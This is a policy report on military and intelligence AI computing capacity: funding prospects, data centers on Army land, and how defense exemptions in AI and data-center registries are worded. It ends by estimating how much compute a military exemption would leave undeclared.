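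Before Congress can pass a reconciliation bill, both chambers must adopt a budget resolution that sets how much committees may spend. The resolution House Republicans published in July included $60 billion for defense, slightly less than the administration wanted for the costs of the Iran war alone, according to Defense Daily's *House Republicans' Blueprint For Reconciliation 3.0 Includes $60 Billion For Defense*. Mesa (2026) reports in *Trump pushes $350B military bill* that the House adopted it by two votes and that the Senate didn't vote on a resolution before the November elections.

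If Congress approved $60 billion in total and cut every item in the request by the same proportion, AI Arsenal would get about $5 billion, enough for 100,000 to 170,000 H100e. It would more likely get nothing, because the war could use up the full $60 billion. The House plan also included $13 billion for intelligence, which could in principle cover the agencies' separate $9 billion chip request.

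### Where the money stood in November

The elections left Republicans only a few weeks to act before Democrats take control of Congress in January. On November 12, President Trump told the Senate to move the $350 billion defense package "IMMEDIATELY", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called that amount the minimum the department needed. However, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the full request looked unlikely to pass and that some Pentagon officials were reportedly working with committees on a smaller budget.

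Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He added that if any reconciliation bill was still possible, it would have to be much smaller and cover the cost of operations in Venezuela and Iran. Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move 'Immediately' On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill* reports that Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, saw no path for a bill of any size before the new Congress.

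The Senate appropriators' bill of November 16 moves nearly $69 billion from the reconciliation request into the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee highlights $47.2 billion for munitions and $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, and MeriTalk also reports $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them. Neither mentions AI Arsenal among the items moved. If all three sums are part of the $69 billion, about $6 billion is left for everything else, a fifth of what AI Arsenal needs.

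The committee hadn't announced whether or when it would meet to debate that bill, according to The Vanguard USA. The White House has asked for exceptions in the next stopgap funding law so that some programs can grow in the meantime. The programs Defense Daily names are munitions, a new battleship and Golden Dome.

AI Arsenal could come back in the budget for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. Democrats may well support some of it, since a shortage of secure computing isn't a partisan problem, but it would have to compete with ships and aircraft for money in the regular budget. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey 2026) points out that the White House issued two very ambitious AI directives within two weeks in 2026. Although such directives can order the Pentagon to use AI faster, only Congress can fund the computers.

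Even if Congress passes a reconciliation bill, the bill might not determine how much compute the department gets. The 2025 reconciliation law gave the military about $152 billion, partly for broad purposes, without the usual explanation linking each provision to a line in the budget. A similar law could give the department a large sum for "AI infrastructure" and let it decide how much to spend on chips. Outsiders would then have to wait for contracts or construction permits to find out.

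### Amazon's government regions

Amazon is the only company with an announced plan on the same scale as AI Arsenal. In November 2025, it said it would invest up to $50 billion in data centers for US government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for AI and supercomputing. It expected to break ground in 2026 and gave no completion date.

At 800 to 1,200 H100e per megawatt,

1,300 MW × 800 ≈ 1.0 million H100e, and 1,300 MW × 1,200 ≈ 1.6 million H100e.

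If the 1.3 gigawatts includes cooling, the result falls to between 870,000 and 1.3 million. The price suggests it doesn't, because $50 billion for 1.3 gigawatts is about $38 billion per gigawatt. That is almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate for a complete AI data center per gigawatt of IT power, which excludes cooling. The price also suggests Amazon intends to fill most of the space with AI chips. If many of these are its own Trainium chips, as at its Indiana campus, the lower end of the range is more likely.

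Only part of this capacity would be for classified work. The program covers Amazon's Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. The Top Secret and Secret regions count as reserved compute. GovCloud is a separate set of data centers for sensitive but unclassified government work. It is closer to shared compute because civilian agencies, contractors, universities and state governments can also use it.

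Amazon hasn't said how it will divide the capacity among the three. If a tenth went to the classified regions, they would gain 100,000 to 160,000 H100e, probably several times what they held in the spring of 2026. If half did, they would gain 520,000 to 780,000, about as much as AI Arsenal.

Amazon's announcement of "up to" $50 billion also sets only a maximum and commits the company to very little. Amazon has no reason to install chips in a top-secret building, where it can't rent them to anyone else, until an agency agrees to pay for them. The program therefore depends on federal budgets too, though less directly. The agencies' $9 billion request may fund some of the same buildings, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

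### Data centers on Army and Air Force land

A July 2025 executive order required the Defense Department to look for sites on its bases that it could lease for large AI projects. The order was aimed at data centers that need more than 100 megawatts, so almost any site that fits it could hold a cluster near the frontier-scale threshold.

The Army is furthest along. In March 2026, it conditionally selected the investment firm Carlyle for a site at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne for one at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The selection gave the companies exclusive rights to negotiate but did not grant them leases. Raw Story's *'It's just not right'* (2026), a summary of a Politico article, described the department in July as already leasing land for data centers, so the Army may have signed at least one lease by then.

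Most of the public detail comes from a weak source, Conservative Free Press' *AI Fortresses Rising Inside U.S. Bases*. It lists the Fort Bliss site at about 1,384 acres, with opening planned for 2027, and the Dugway site at about 1,201 acres, with opening planned for 2029. It also names Fort Hood in Texas and Fort Bragg in North Carolina as Army sites. It lists five Air Force bases with more than 3,000 acres on offer: Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Robins in Georgia and McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey. In November 2026, the Army offered nine more sites.

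Land area is a poor measure of computing power, but it allows a rough comparison. Amazon's Indiana campus covers about 1,200 acres, almost exactly the same area as the Dugway site, and had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. At the same density, Dugway would hold about 470,000 H100e and Fort Bliss about 540,000. These estimates could easily be too low, because Amazon plans to run about three times as much power on the Indiana site. They could also be far too high if the developers build on only a small part of each plot.

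### What the Army gets for its land

Under these leases, a company designs, finances, builds, owns and runs the data center for 50 years and removes it at the end. The Army keeps the land and receives some of the computing power instead of cash rent. The company sells the rest on the open market. Carlyle is an investor, not a cloud company, so the chips at Fort Bliss may well belong to a tenant. The site could then involve up to four parties: the Army as landlord, Carlyle as owner of the building, a cloud company as owner of the chips, and the cloud company's customers. Whether a military exemption would cover such a site depends on the exemption's wording.

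The law behind the leases gives some idea of how much computing the Army can expect. It allows a military department to lease land it doesn't currently need, but requires payment worth at least the fair market value, in cash or in kind. Suppose the land at Fort Bliss is worth $50,000 an acre, which is generous for desert, and the annual rent is 8 percent of that:

1,384 acres × $50,000 × 8% ≈ $5.5 million a year.

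At $1.90 to $2.20 per GPU-hour, that rent pays for about 290 to 330 H100s running all year, less than a thousandth of what the site might hold. Land with a large power connection can be worth far more. At $1 million an acre, the rent would pay for 5,800 to 6,700 H100s, somewhat more than the H100e of Tuolumne, a smaller system of the same design as El Capitan.

So the Army won't get a frontier-scale cluster from the rent alone unless it negotiates much better terms than the legal minimum. But with a large data center on its base, it could rent another 50,000 H100e within months if it had the money, instead of waiting years for its own building. At the prices above, this would cost $0.8–1.0 billion a year.

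The Army's control over the rest of the site is less clear. The same law lets a military department revoke a lease at any time unless it gives up that right, and investors putting billions into a building will probably insist that it does.

### Chips, power and accreditation

Finding enough chips shouldn't be the main problem. Chipmakers probably sold more than 6 million H100e in the second quarter of 2026, so even a million H100e would be about two weeks of world production. The department would have to compete with companies that order years ahead, though the Defense Production Act lets it put its orders first. But using that power to get hundreds of thousands of GPUs would take them from the American companies that supply the military with AI models.

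Power is harder to secure because it has to be available at a particular place. A data center at Fort Bliss with 540,000 H100e would draw 450 to 675 megawatts before cooling. Record demand on El Paso's electric utility is roughly 2.4 gigawatts, and Meta is already building a data center in the city that could grow to one gigawatt. The developer would probably need its own gas turbines or new power lines, so opening more than a first phase in 2027 looks optimistic. The Dugway site is more remote, but it is due to open two years later.

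Accreditation mostly affects AI Arsenal and the classified regions. A SCIF has to meet detailed rules on walls, doors, alarms and stray electronic signals, and inspectors have to approve it before anyone can use it for secret work. The builders often need background checks or supervision by cleared guards. AI Arsenal carries an additional risk because the department wants to construct the buildings and buy the chips at the same time. If construction runs a year late, the GPUs will sit in a warehouse while Nvidia sells newer ones. Ordering the chips later would avoid this, but a delay in chip supply could then leave an expensive building empty.

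The data centers on bases have a different security problem because most of each site would be an ordinary commercial facility, with civilian technicians and customers the Army didn't choose, next to a part that might handle military secrets. Members of Congress have raised concerns about foreign technology at these sites, according to Conservative Free Press.

### Opposition

The Army received 200 proposals when it asked companies for ideas on data centers, manufacturing and other upgrades (Myers, 2026, *The Army wants to build a better data center*). People who live near the bases worry about land, water and electricity bills, as do people near large data centers elsewhere. Local zoning boards usually have little say over federal land, so opponents have to rely on utility regulators, the courts or Congress.

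The House defense spending bill now requires scrutiny of proposed data centers on military installations (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). A House amendment to the annual defense policy bill could slow or stop some of the Army's projects. Neither bill had become law by mid-November, but developers who must borrow billions of dollars may hesitate to start while either bill could still change their lease terms.

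## How defense exemptions are worded and what could be moved under them

Governments have little experience exempting military computers from declaration. The European Union's data center registry leaves out defense sites. In 2023 the United States ordered companies to report large AI clusters, but it dropped the requirement before the rule was final. Most other texts are researchers' drafts. They differ mainly in whether they exempt a purpose, an owner or a site, so a data center on leased Army land could be fully exempt under one wording and have to be fully declared under another.

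### Exemptions by purpose

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023), known as the Energy Efficiency Directive, requires data centers to report their energy use if they have at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, according to the European Commission. At 800 to 1,200 H100e per megawatt, that is 400 to 600 H100e of recent chips, so the requirement covers data centers far below frontier scale. France's Asgard draws about three times the threshold, and France would have to report it without the directive's defense exemption.

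The first reports were due on September 15, 2024, according to Wallonia's *Submit the report for data centers under the Energy Efficiency Directive*. Operators report figures such as location, floor area and electricity use. They don't report the number of AI chips, but the installed power puts a rough upper limit on that number. The public can see only aggregated data from the database. Data centers must also publish information on their own energy performance, as the European Commission (2026) notes in a draft regulation.

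The directive exempts data centers "used for, or providing their services exclusively with the final aim of" defense and civil protection. As placed, "exclusively" applies to centers that provide services, such as a cloud company's, and not to those "used for" defense. An operator could therefore argue that a partly military site is exempt because the armed forces use it. A court would probably reject that reading, since it would make the rest of the clause nearly pointless, but a treaty that copied the wording would have the same ambiguity. "Final aim" is also broad. A data center where an arms company designs missiles has a defense aim even if the armed forces never use it.

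The clause doesn't specify who decides whether a site qualifies. In practice, the operator decides first, by not filing a report, and a national authority would have to notice and object. The rules also vary by country. According to EUDCA, the European data center industry's association, member states can require more sites to report, and Germany applies its threshold to a site's grid connection instead of its IT equipment.

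EUDCA also says that operators don't have to report information that EU or national law protects as a business secret or as confidential, and that member states may define such information broadly. A company with one secret customer among a hundred couldn't call its site exclusively military, but it might still be able to withhold some figures.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of the type of entity involved, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The Act doesn't create a register of compute clusters, but negotiators could easily borrow its wording for one. A company's classified cloud would then be exempt, just like a ministry's own machine room. The exemption applies only "where and in so far" as the purpose is military, defence or national security, so a regulator could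 exempt only the army's servers at a shared site.

The Act's preamble deals with mixed use more clearly than the energy directive does. A system sold for both military and civilian purposes has to comply, and so does a military system that someone later uses for civilian work, even temporarily. Under an equivalent rule for clusters, a military cluster would lose its exemption as soon as its owner rented out spare capacity for civilian work.

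It is less clear who would judge a claim of national security. The Act leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, so a government would first judge its own claim, though the courts might disagree. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis published on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that the exception conflicts with earlier EU case law. In 2020, for example, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU privacy law applied to telephone companies that had to keep customers' data for national security, because the companies processing the data were private.

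According to the same analysis, national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which covers ordinary police work and is not exempt. A cluster that searches video for both terrorists and burglars would serve both purposes. The scope of the word "military" is also unclear. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) asked whether the exclusion in the draft Act would also cover peacekeeping, conflict prevention and helping other countries fight terrorism.

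### Exemptions by owner

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 is the closest any country has come to a national register of AI clusters. It used the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that gives the president powers over industry, to require reports from companies and others that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster. They had to report "the existence and location of these clusters" and their total computing power. The initial threshold was 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second in a single data center. In 8-bit arithmetic that is

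10<sup>20</sup> ÷ (2 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 50,000 H100e.

The order didn't specify the precision, and in 16-bit arithmetic 100,000 H100s would reach the threshold. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that kept the 10<sup>20</sup> threshold and would have required quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the rule never took effect.

Neither the order's cluster clause nor the proposed rule explicitly exempted the military. But both dealt with the private sector, and the Commerce Department was very unlikely to demand quarterly reports from the Pentagon, so government-owned compute would have been nearly exempt in practice. Amazon would have had to report a classified cluster above the threshold, because the company possesses the hardware, and officials would presumably have had to treat the report as secret.

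The gap for government machines would have made no difference at the time. El Capitan, the largest known US military or weapons-laboratory cluster, has 44,100 H100e, which is below the threshold even in 8-bit arithmetic.

An owner-based exemption is the easiest kind to administer because a regulator can settle a dispute by asking for the bill of sale, without needing to know what the machine is doing. Its weakness is that ownership can be transferred quickly on paper.

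### Exemptions by site

The most detailed draft treaty has no military exemption. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, to stop the development of AI far beyond human ability. Each member would have to register every cluster of more than 16 H100e (about $500,000 worth of chips) within 120 days. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and members would update it at least every 90 days.

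At that threshold, the register would include Central Command's planned 28 H100s and almost every other machine described so far. The Chinese military laboratory that asked for exactly sixteen H100s would narrowly avoid registration, provided it had no other chips.

The treaty's technical body would adapt its inspection methods to each facility's "sensitivity as relevant to national security" and to the likelihood that it is used for AI. A military cluster might have more automated monitoring, fewer visits by foreign inspectors and stricter rules for those admitted. Scher and colleagues present this as a compromise with armed forces and intelligence agencies that may not want any monitoring, but admit that it could make the treaty look unfair.

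Read literally, the draft also protects the two leading powers, perhaps unintentionally, by letting each veto inspections of its own bases. A member that suspects a hidden cluster can request a challenge inspection, and the host country must grant access within 24 hours. But the inspection first needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China.

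However, neither government could keep its registered clusters secret from the other, because the technical body must pass everything it receives to both. The Pentagon would in effect be giving Beijing the address and chip count of each classified cluster, which is much more than the European registry requires.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose "No colocation with sensitive military facilities" for AI data centers, because an inspector who comes to count chips might learn other secrets. They rate this measure as highly feasible within one or two years. The US Army, by contrast, plans to lease land on its bases to data center developers.

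The best model for a site-based exemption comes from nuclear inspections. The United States lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, inspect its nuclear facilities except those with "direct national security significance". The US government alone decides which facilities qualify. A similar clause for AI would let each state draw up its own list of exempt data centers.

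| Text | What it covers | What it exempts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Data centers from 500 kW, about 400–600 H100e | Defense and civil protection purposes | The operator, then national authorities |
| EU AI Act | AI systems, not clusters | Exclusively military, defense or national security purposes | The member state, then the courts |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Clusters from about 50,000 H100e | Nothing explicitly, in effect government-owned clusters | The Commerce Department |
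| Draft superintelligence treaty | Clusters above 16 H100e | Nothing, but sensitive sites get lighter inspections | The technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes |
| US agreement with the IAEA | Nuclear facilities | Sites with national security significance | The US government |

### The case for and against an exemption

Supporters of exemptions often begin by appealing to sovereignty. In the AI Act's preamble, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, EU legislators justify the exemption partly on the grounds that the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states. They also consider public international law the more appropriate framework for defense.

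Military planners have the more practical objection that a register of clusters is also a list of targets. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips in known places, because other countries could disable them if a state broke the agreement, but a general would be unlikely to agree. Inspectors might also learn things unrelated to AI, for instance at an agency that uses its GPUs to break codes.

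Supporters also argue that states with secrets won't sign a treaty without an exemption, and that a treaty with gaps is better than none. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expect on-site inspections to raise concerns about privacy and sovereignty, especially between countries that distrust each other. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to inspections delayed arms control during the Cold War. It recommends inspecting only the largest clusters, for example by checking randomly chosen racks for signs that someone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment.

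Opponents answer that an exemption would free the most important clusters from control. Scher and Thiergart consider well-resourced governments the main threat to an agreement, and armed forces and intelligence agencies are the parts of government best equipped to run a secret project. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control. It doesn't assess legal or sovereignty problems, but its principle would rule out exempting clusters that large.

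Scher and colleagues add that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world stock. Their draft bans training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and they calculate that 10,000 H100e could reach that limit in 1.2 days. On the same assumptions, El Capitan could reach it in a little over six hours. The French defense ministry's Asgard, with 2,300 H100e, could reach it in about five days, so exempting that ministry alone would be enough to undermine the ban.

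If the treaty instead sets its limit at the scale of Grok 4, the largest training run known from 2025, Asgard would need about seven years to reach it on the same assumptions, so exempting the cluster would do little harm. The earlier estimate of 17 years assumed slower 16-bit arithmetic and lower utilization. The two sides could therefore both be right about different treaties, because exempting even a small cluster is more dangerous when the limit on training is lower.

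Secrecy is a much stronger argument against inspections than against declarations. Foreign inspectors in a classified hall could see things that its owner has good reason to hide. But the United States has published El Capitan's location, owner and chip count without revealing its weapons simulations. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union went further and exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement, as Scher and colleagues point out. A large AI cluster is about as hard to hide from satellites as a missile silo, so a rival would learn little new from a declaration. The secrecy objection is stronger for a small intelligence cluster whose existence is secret.

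Another nuclear rule suggests a possible compromise. A country without nuclear weapons may withdraw uranium from inspection to fuel a military submarine, but it must keep the IAEA informed of the total amount. An AI treaty could similarly let each state declare one national total of exempt compute without giving locations. If inspectors also tracked every new chip from the factory, as Koopmanschap and Barten recommend, they could check that total by subtracting the compute open to inspection from all the compute they had tracked to that state.

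Technology may eventually make exemptions less necessary. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that would check what chips are doing without revealing the owner's models, data or code. One kind would intercept the traffic between chips, and another would measure their power use. An armed force could accept such checks more easily than visits by foreign inspectors. But Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around these methods until much more research is done, so a treaty signed soon would have to rely mainly on people.

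### A commercial data center on Army land

Suppose a company leases land on an Army base and builds a data center there with 400,000 H100e. The company owns the chips. It rents the Army 20,000 H100e in a separate secure hall and rents the rest to the public.

| Wording of the exemption | H100e declared |
|---|---|
| Compute that the government owns | 400,000 |
| Any data center on a military base | 0 |
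| Halls approved for classified work | 380,000 |
| Data centers used exclusively for defense | 400,000 |
| Compute in so far as its use is for defense | 380,000 |
| Any data center used for defense | 0 |

The owner-based exemption exempts nothing here because the Army owns only the land. If the Army had bought its 20,000 H100e and placed them in the company's building, the company would declare 380,000. Under a site-based exemption, the company would declare 380,000 if "site" means the hall and nothing if it means the base. A drafter could write "military site" without noticing that it could mean either.

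The exclusive-purpose exemption is less strict than it looks, because the company could put the Army's hall in a separate building. EU law defines a data center as a structure or a group of structures, so the company could call that building a data center used exclusively for defense. The total declared would fall to 380,000, which is still a sensible result.

Under Executive Order 14110, the company would have reported the whole cluster, but the Commerce Department might not have learned how much of it served the Army. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, all 400,000 H100e would go into the register, but the Army's hall would get gentler inspections.

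Even a strict rule could be hard to enforce at this site, because inspectors would have to pass through the Army's gate to reach a commercial building. A base commander could keep them out during an exercise or a security alert without claiming any exemption for the data center. Scher and Thiergart advise separating military and commercial facilities, which would prevent this only if governments did it before construction.

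### Turning a commercial cluster into a military one

Exempt compute can grow without the military buying any chips, most simply through a change in a commercial site's legal status. Under an owner-based exemption, however, a defense ministry would have to buy the chips, but it could immediately lease them back to the company, which would keep running its chatbot on them. A drafter could prevent this by requiring that the government both own and use the chips.

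If military bases are exempt, the government need only redraw a base's boundary to exempt a data center. It can do this quickly when the land is already federal. In April 2025, the US Interior Department transferred about 110,000 acres along the Mexican border in New Mexico to the Army for three years, and the Army made the strip part of Fort Huachuca, in neighboring Arizona. The purpose was border enforcement, but the same procedure could bring a data center that is already on federal land inside a base without moving any equipment.

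An exclusive-purpose exemption blocks both tricks as long as civilian customers remain, but it doesn't stop a defense ministry from renting the whole site. Anthropic's agreement to rent all of Colossus 1 shows that one customer can rent about 300,000 H100e at once. If the customer had been the Defense Department, the site could have become exclusively military on the day the contract began, even though xAI would still have owned it.

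No government is publicly known to have reclassified a commercial AI cluster as military. This is only weak evidence that governments wouldn't do it, because no registry of AI clusters exists yet. The European registry covers energy use, which gives governments little reason to hide an AI cluster from it.

### Military tenants in commercial halls

Armed forces can easily become customers of commercial data centers, and such arrangements are common. Israel's military has used Microsoft's data centers, and China's has rented GPU hours from Paratera. Neither company is known to have used its military customer to avoid declaring a site.

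Operators would have the strongest incentive to seek a defense exemption if any defense use exempted the whole data center, because they could qualify by renting one rack to an air base. Limiting the exemption to exclusive defense use removes that incentive, because a single civilian customer keeps the site in the register. Under the AI Act's "in so far" wording, the exempt part grows with the military's share of use, and a regulator would need usage figures to check that share. Those figures may be more sensitive than the size of the building.

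An owner-based exemption raises a different problem in colocation data centers, where customers install their own servers in a building that another company operates. The Government of Ireland's *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations* confirms that such sites must report under the EU rules. If an army owned some of the racks, the operator would have to subtract them from its figures to keep them out of the declared total. Anyone who knew the building's full capacity could then work out the army's share.

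### Emergency powers

In a crisis, a government could take commercial compute without waiting for a contract. The US Defense Production Act lets the president give government orders priority and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. An order under the act could in principle require a cloud company to run the military's work before anyone else's.

The act would not make the military the owner of the chips. The original law allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. An exemption based on ownership would therefore not apply to a cluster that served the Army under a priority order. An exemption for clusters used exclusively for military purposes would apply only if the Army took all the capacity, while the "in so far" wording would exempt whatever part the Army used.

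The US government would need another power to take the chips themselves, such as eminent domain, which lets it take private property for public use if it compensates the owner. Scher and colleagues mention eminent domain as a way to gather chips into monitored facilities, but a government could also use it to move chips out of them. China's mobilization law already permits requisition in wartime. All three kinds of exemption could cover the chips if a state owned them, used them only for defense, and designated the site as military.

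The US government has used the Defense Production Act for AI, but only to get information. In early 2024, the White House said it had used the act to make developers of the most powerful systems report to the Commerce Department. In February 2026, during its dispute with Anthropic, the Defense Department reportedly threatened to use the act to obtain the company's model on the department's terms. The department instead designated the company a supply-chain risk. There is no public record of the government taking over AI chips or a data center under the act.

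In August 2021, the US Defense Department activated the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which airlines agree in advance to provide planes in an emergency, and used 18 airliners to help move people evacuated from Afghanistan. The airlines still owned the planes and supplied the crews. A reserve of AI compute could work the same way, with a peacetime contract that gives the armed forces the right to use a commercial cluster in an emergency. The cluster would be civilian when it was declared but could later be put to military use.

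The draft superintelligence treaty would reveal some of these changes, because members would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, or report the move as soon as practicable in an emergency. The notice rule wouldn't apply if the chips stayed in place and only the owner, customer or base boundary changed. The treaty's register would still help, because it would already contain the cluster's location and serial numbers. In the European registry, the operator of a newly exempt site could stop filing, and the public might never notice because they see only totals.

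## How large a share a military exemption would leave undeclared

At the end of 2025, the world's armed forces, intelligence agencies and nuclear weapons laboratories owned or had reserved about 170,000 H100e, or 0.9 percent (plausible range 0.4 to 2.5 percent) of the 20 million H100e sold by then. The undeclared share would rise to about 3 percent if governments also reclassified a few large commercial sites, and could in theory exceed half if any defense use exempted a whole data center from declaration.

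### Adding up the holdings

Each share is a holding divided by the world stock. For El Capitan, that is

44,100 ÷ 20,000,000 ≈ 0.22 percent.

| Holding, end of 2025 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, owned | 52,000 (0.26%) | 62,000 (0.31%) | 115,000 (0.58%) |
| United States, reserved | 5,000 (0.03%) | 25,000 (0.13%) | 90,000 (0.45%) |
| China, owned or reserved | 10,000 (0.05%) | 50,000 (0.25%) | 200,000 (1.0%) |
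| France, owned | 4,000 (0.02%) | 5,000 (0.03%) | 6,000 (0.03%) |
| Seven other states, owned | 0 | 14,000 (0.07%) | 35,000 (0.18%) |
| Britain, Australia, Germany and NATO, reserved | 1,000 (0.01%) | 14,000 (0.07%) | 48,000 (0.24%) |
| **Owned and reserved** | **72,000 (0.4%)** | **170,000 (0.9%)** | **494,000 (2.5%)** |
| United States, potentially reclassified | 0 | 300,000 (1.5%) | 470,000 (2.4%) |
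| China, potentially reclassified | 0 | 48,000 (0.24%) | 81,000 (0.41%) |
| Other states, potentially reclassified | 0 | 45,000 (0.23%) | 45,000 (0.23%) |
| **Total with reclassified sites** | **72,000 (0.4%)** | **563,000 (2.8%)** | **1,090,000 (5.5%)** |

The first row starts with the 52,000 H100e in publicly known machines of the Defense Department and the weapons laboratories. The middle column adds 10,000 for the NSA, roughly what it would own if a tenth of the power at its two main sites went to modern AI chips. The high column instead adds 63,000, based on half of the power at those sites going to such chips.

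For the US classified cloud, the middle figure is close to what the emergency $800 million would buy, which is a rough guide to how much compute the agencies already had. The high figure is what the Defense Department could rent if it spent the whole ceiling of its main cloud contract on GPUs. Epoch AI reports that GPU-hour prices have risen about 30 percent in 2026, so the full ceiling would now rent about 70,000 H100s.

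The figures for China and the other states come from the estimates already made for each. The reclassified rows are hypothetical examples, since no government is publicly known to have reclassified a commercial cluster. The American examples are the size of Colossus 1 and of Amazon's Indiana campus. The Chinese examples are the Ulanqab and Horinger sites as of 2026. The example elsewhere, at 45,000 H100e, is the platform Mistral plans in France.

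Only about two-fifths of the middle total of 170,000 H100e comes from machines or purchases with a public record. The high total is probably too high, because it assumes that every estimate is wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a high total of about 350,000 H100e, or 1.7 percent.

The choice of world total matters less. The middle estimate is 1.1 percent of the 16 million H100e that were probably running at the end of 2025, and 0.5 percent of the 31 million sold by mid-2026.

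How much an exemption leaves undeclared also depends on the minimum size for declaration, since a state wouldn't have to declare anything smaller anyway. Among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would regulate clusters from 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, and one by Anthony Aguirre would regulate them from 10<sup>18</sup>. In 8-bit arithmetic, those thresholds are 50 and 500 H100e, so both would cover El Capitan, Asgard and most of the other large machines described so far. None of these machines reaches the revoked US executive order's threshold of 50,000 H100e.

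### How much more could be hidden

Chip sales set the broadest limit on secret holdings. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a named company. They write "chips", but their totals match Epoch AI's in H100e. They think much of the rest is traceable too, which leaves on the order of a million with no known owner, or about 5 percent of the stock.

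Smuggling to China probably accounts for a large part of that million. If the million includes all of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e, about 340,000 are left for all secret buyers elsewhere. Adding those to the middle estimate gives 510,000 H100e, or 2.6 percent, which is almost the same as the high column. The match is reassuring, but it is partly luck because the million is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

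Sales records can also list a chip under the wrong buyer or country. Nvidia often sells through server assemblers, so a defense ministry's purchase may first appear under an assembler's name. According to Epoch AI, about 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue in its last fiscal year came from customers headquartered in Taiwan. Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of its data-center revenue from those customers ultimately came from buyers in the United States and Europe.

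Knowing who owns chips doesn't show where they are, either. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15 percent of the world's chips, about 3 million H100e. Another 4 million or so had been sold by the end of 2025 but were probably not running yet. An inspector who compared sales with working clusters would have to explain that gap, which is more than 20 times the middle estimate of military compute, before concluding anything about secret machines.

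Corporate ownership figures are almost useless for limiting estimates of the classified cloud's size. Even for CoreWeave, which publishes far more about its fleet than Amazon or Microsoft, Epoch AI's 90 percent range runs from 811,000 to 866,000 H100e. That spread of 55,000 is about twice the middle estimate for the whole US classified cloud. Constantin (2026) reports in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that CoreWeave and the contractor Leidos will run CoreWeave's cloud in data centers accredited for top-secret intelligence. Epoch AI will probably count those chips simply as CoreWeave's.

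Budgets give a somewhat better limit for the intelligence agencies. Racks of Nvidia's GB200s cost less than $50,000 per GPU with networking, by Epoch AI's reckoning, or about $20,000 per H100e. At that price, 1 percent of the $78.1 billion National Intelligence Program would buy

$0.78 billion ÷ $20,000 ≈ 39,000 H100e a year,

if the agencies already had somewhere to put them. Spending 5 percent would buy about 195,000. But the emergency purchase that the White House had to fund from other programs was itself only about 1 percent of the intelligence budget, which makes a hidden 5 percent hard to believe.

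The US defense budget is too large to set a useful limit on undeclared compute. The administration's $1.1 trillion base request for 2027 is $242.4 billion more than Congress passed for 2026, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, so the 2026 bill was about $860 billion. One percent of that would buy 430,000 H100e at the same price. Outsiders can't rule out a misdescribed 1 percent from the accounts alone, because the Pentagon has just failed its ninth audit, as Newsroom America reports. The department's AI chief complained in May 2026 that he was short of compute, which is better evidence against such a purchase.

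Outsiders can infer little about the total from electricity use. At the Stargate Abilene site's 864 H100e per megawatt, the middle estimate would require about 200 megawatts of IT power and the high estimate about 570. Neither amount would stand out in national statistics if it were spread over a dozen countries. Power supply limits estimates for individual sites more tightly. For example, the NSA's two main sites could together hold at most 71,000 to 125,000 H100e, even if they were used only for AI.

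### What the verification literature says about finding clusters

Researchers who study verification broadly agree that outsiders can find large AI data centers and will miss small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical limit for satellite images at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100e. A site of that size needs cooling equipment that is rare on such small buildings, while a smaller cluster's cooling looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten base the limit mainly on one test, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may be better at finding small sites.

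Because the limit is in megawatts, more efficient chips raise the amount of compute that can stay below it. By Epoch AI's figures for power per GPU, 10 megawatts can run about 6,800 H100s or about 4,800 B200s, and those B200s have as much computing power as about 11,000 H100s.

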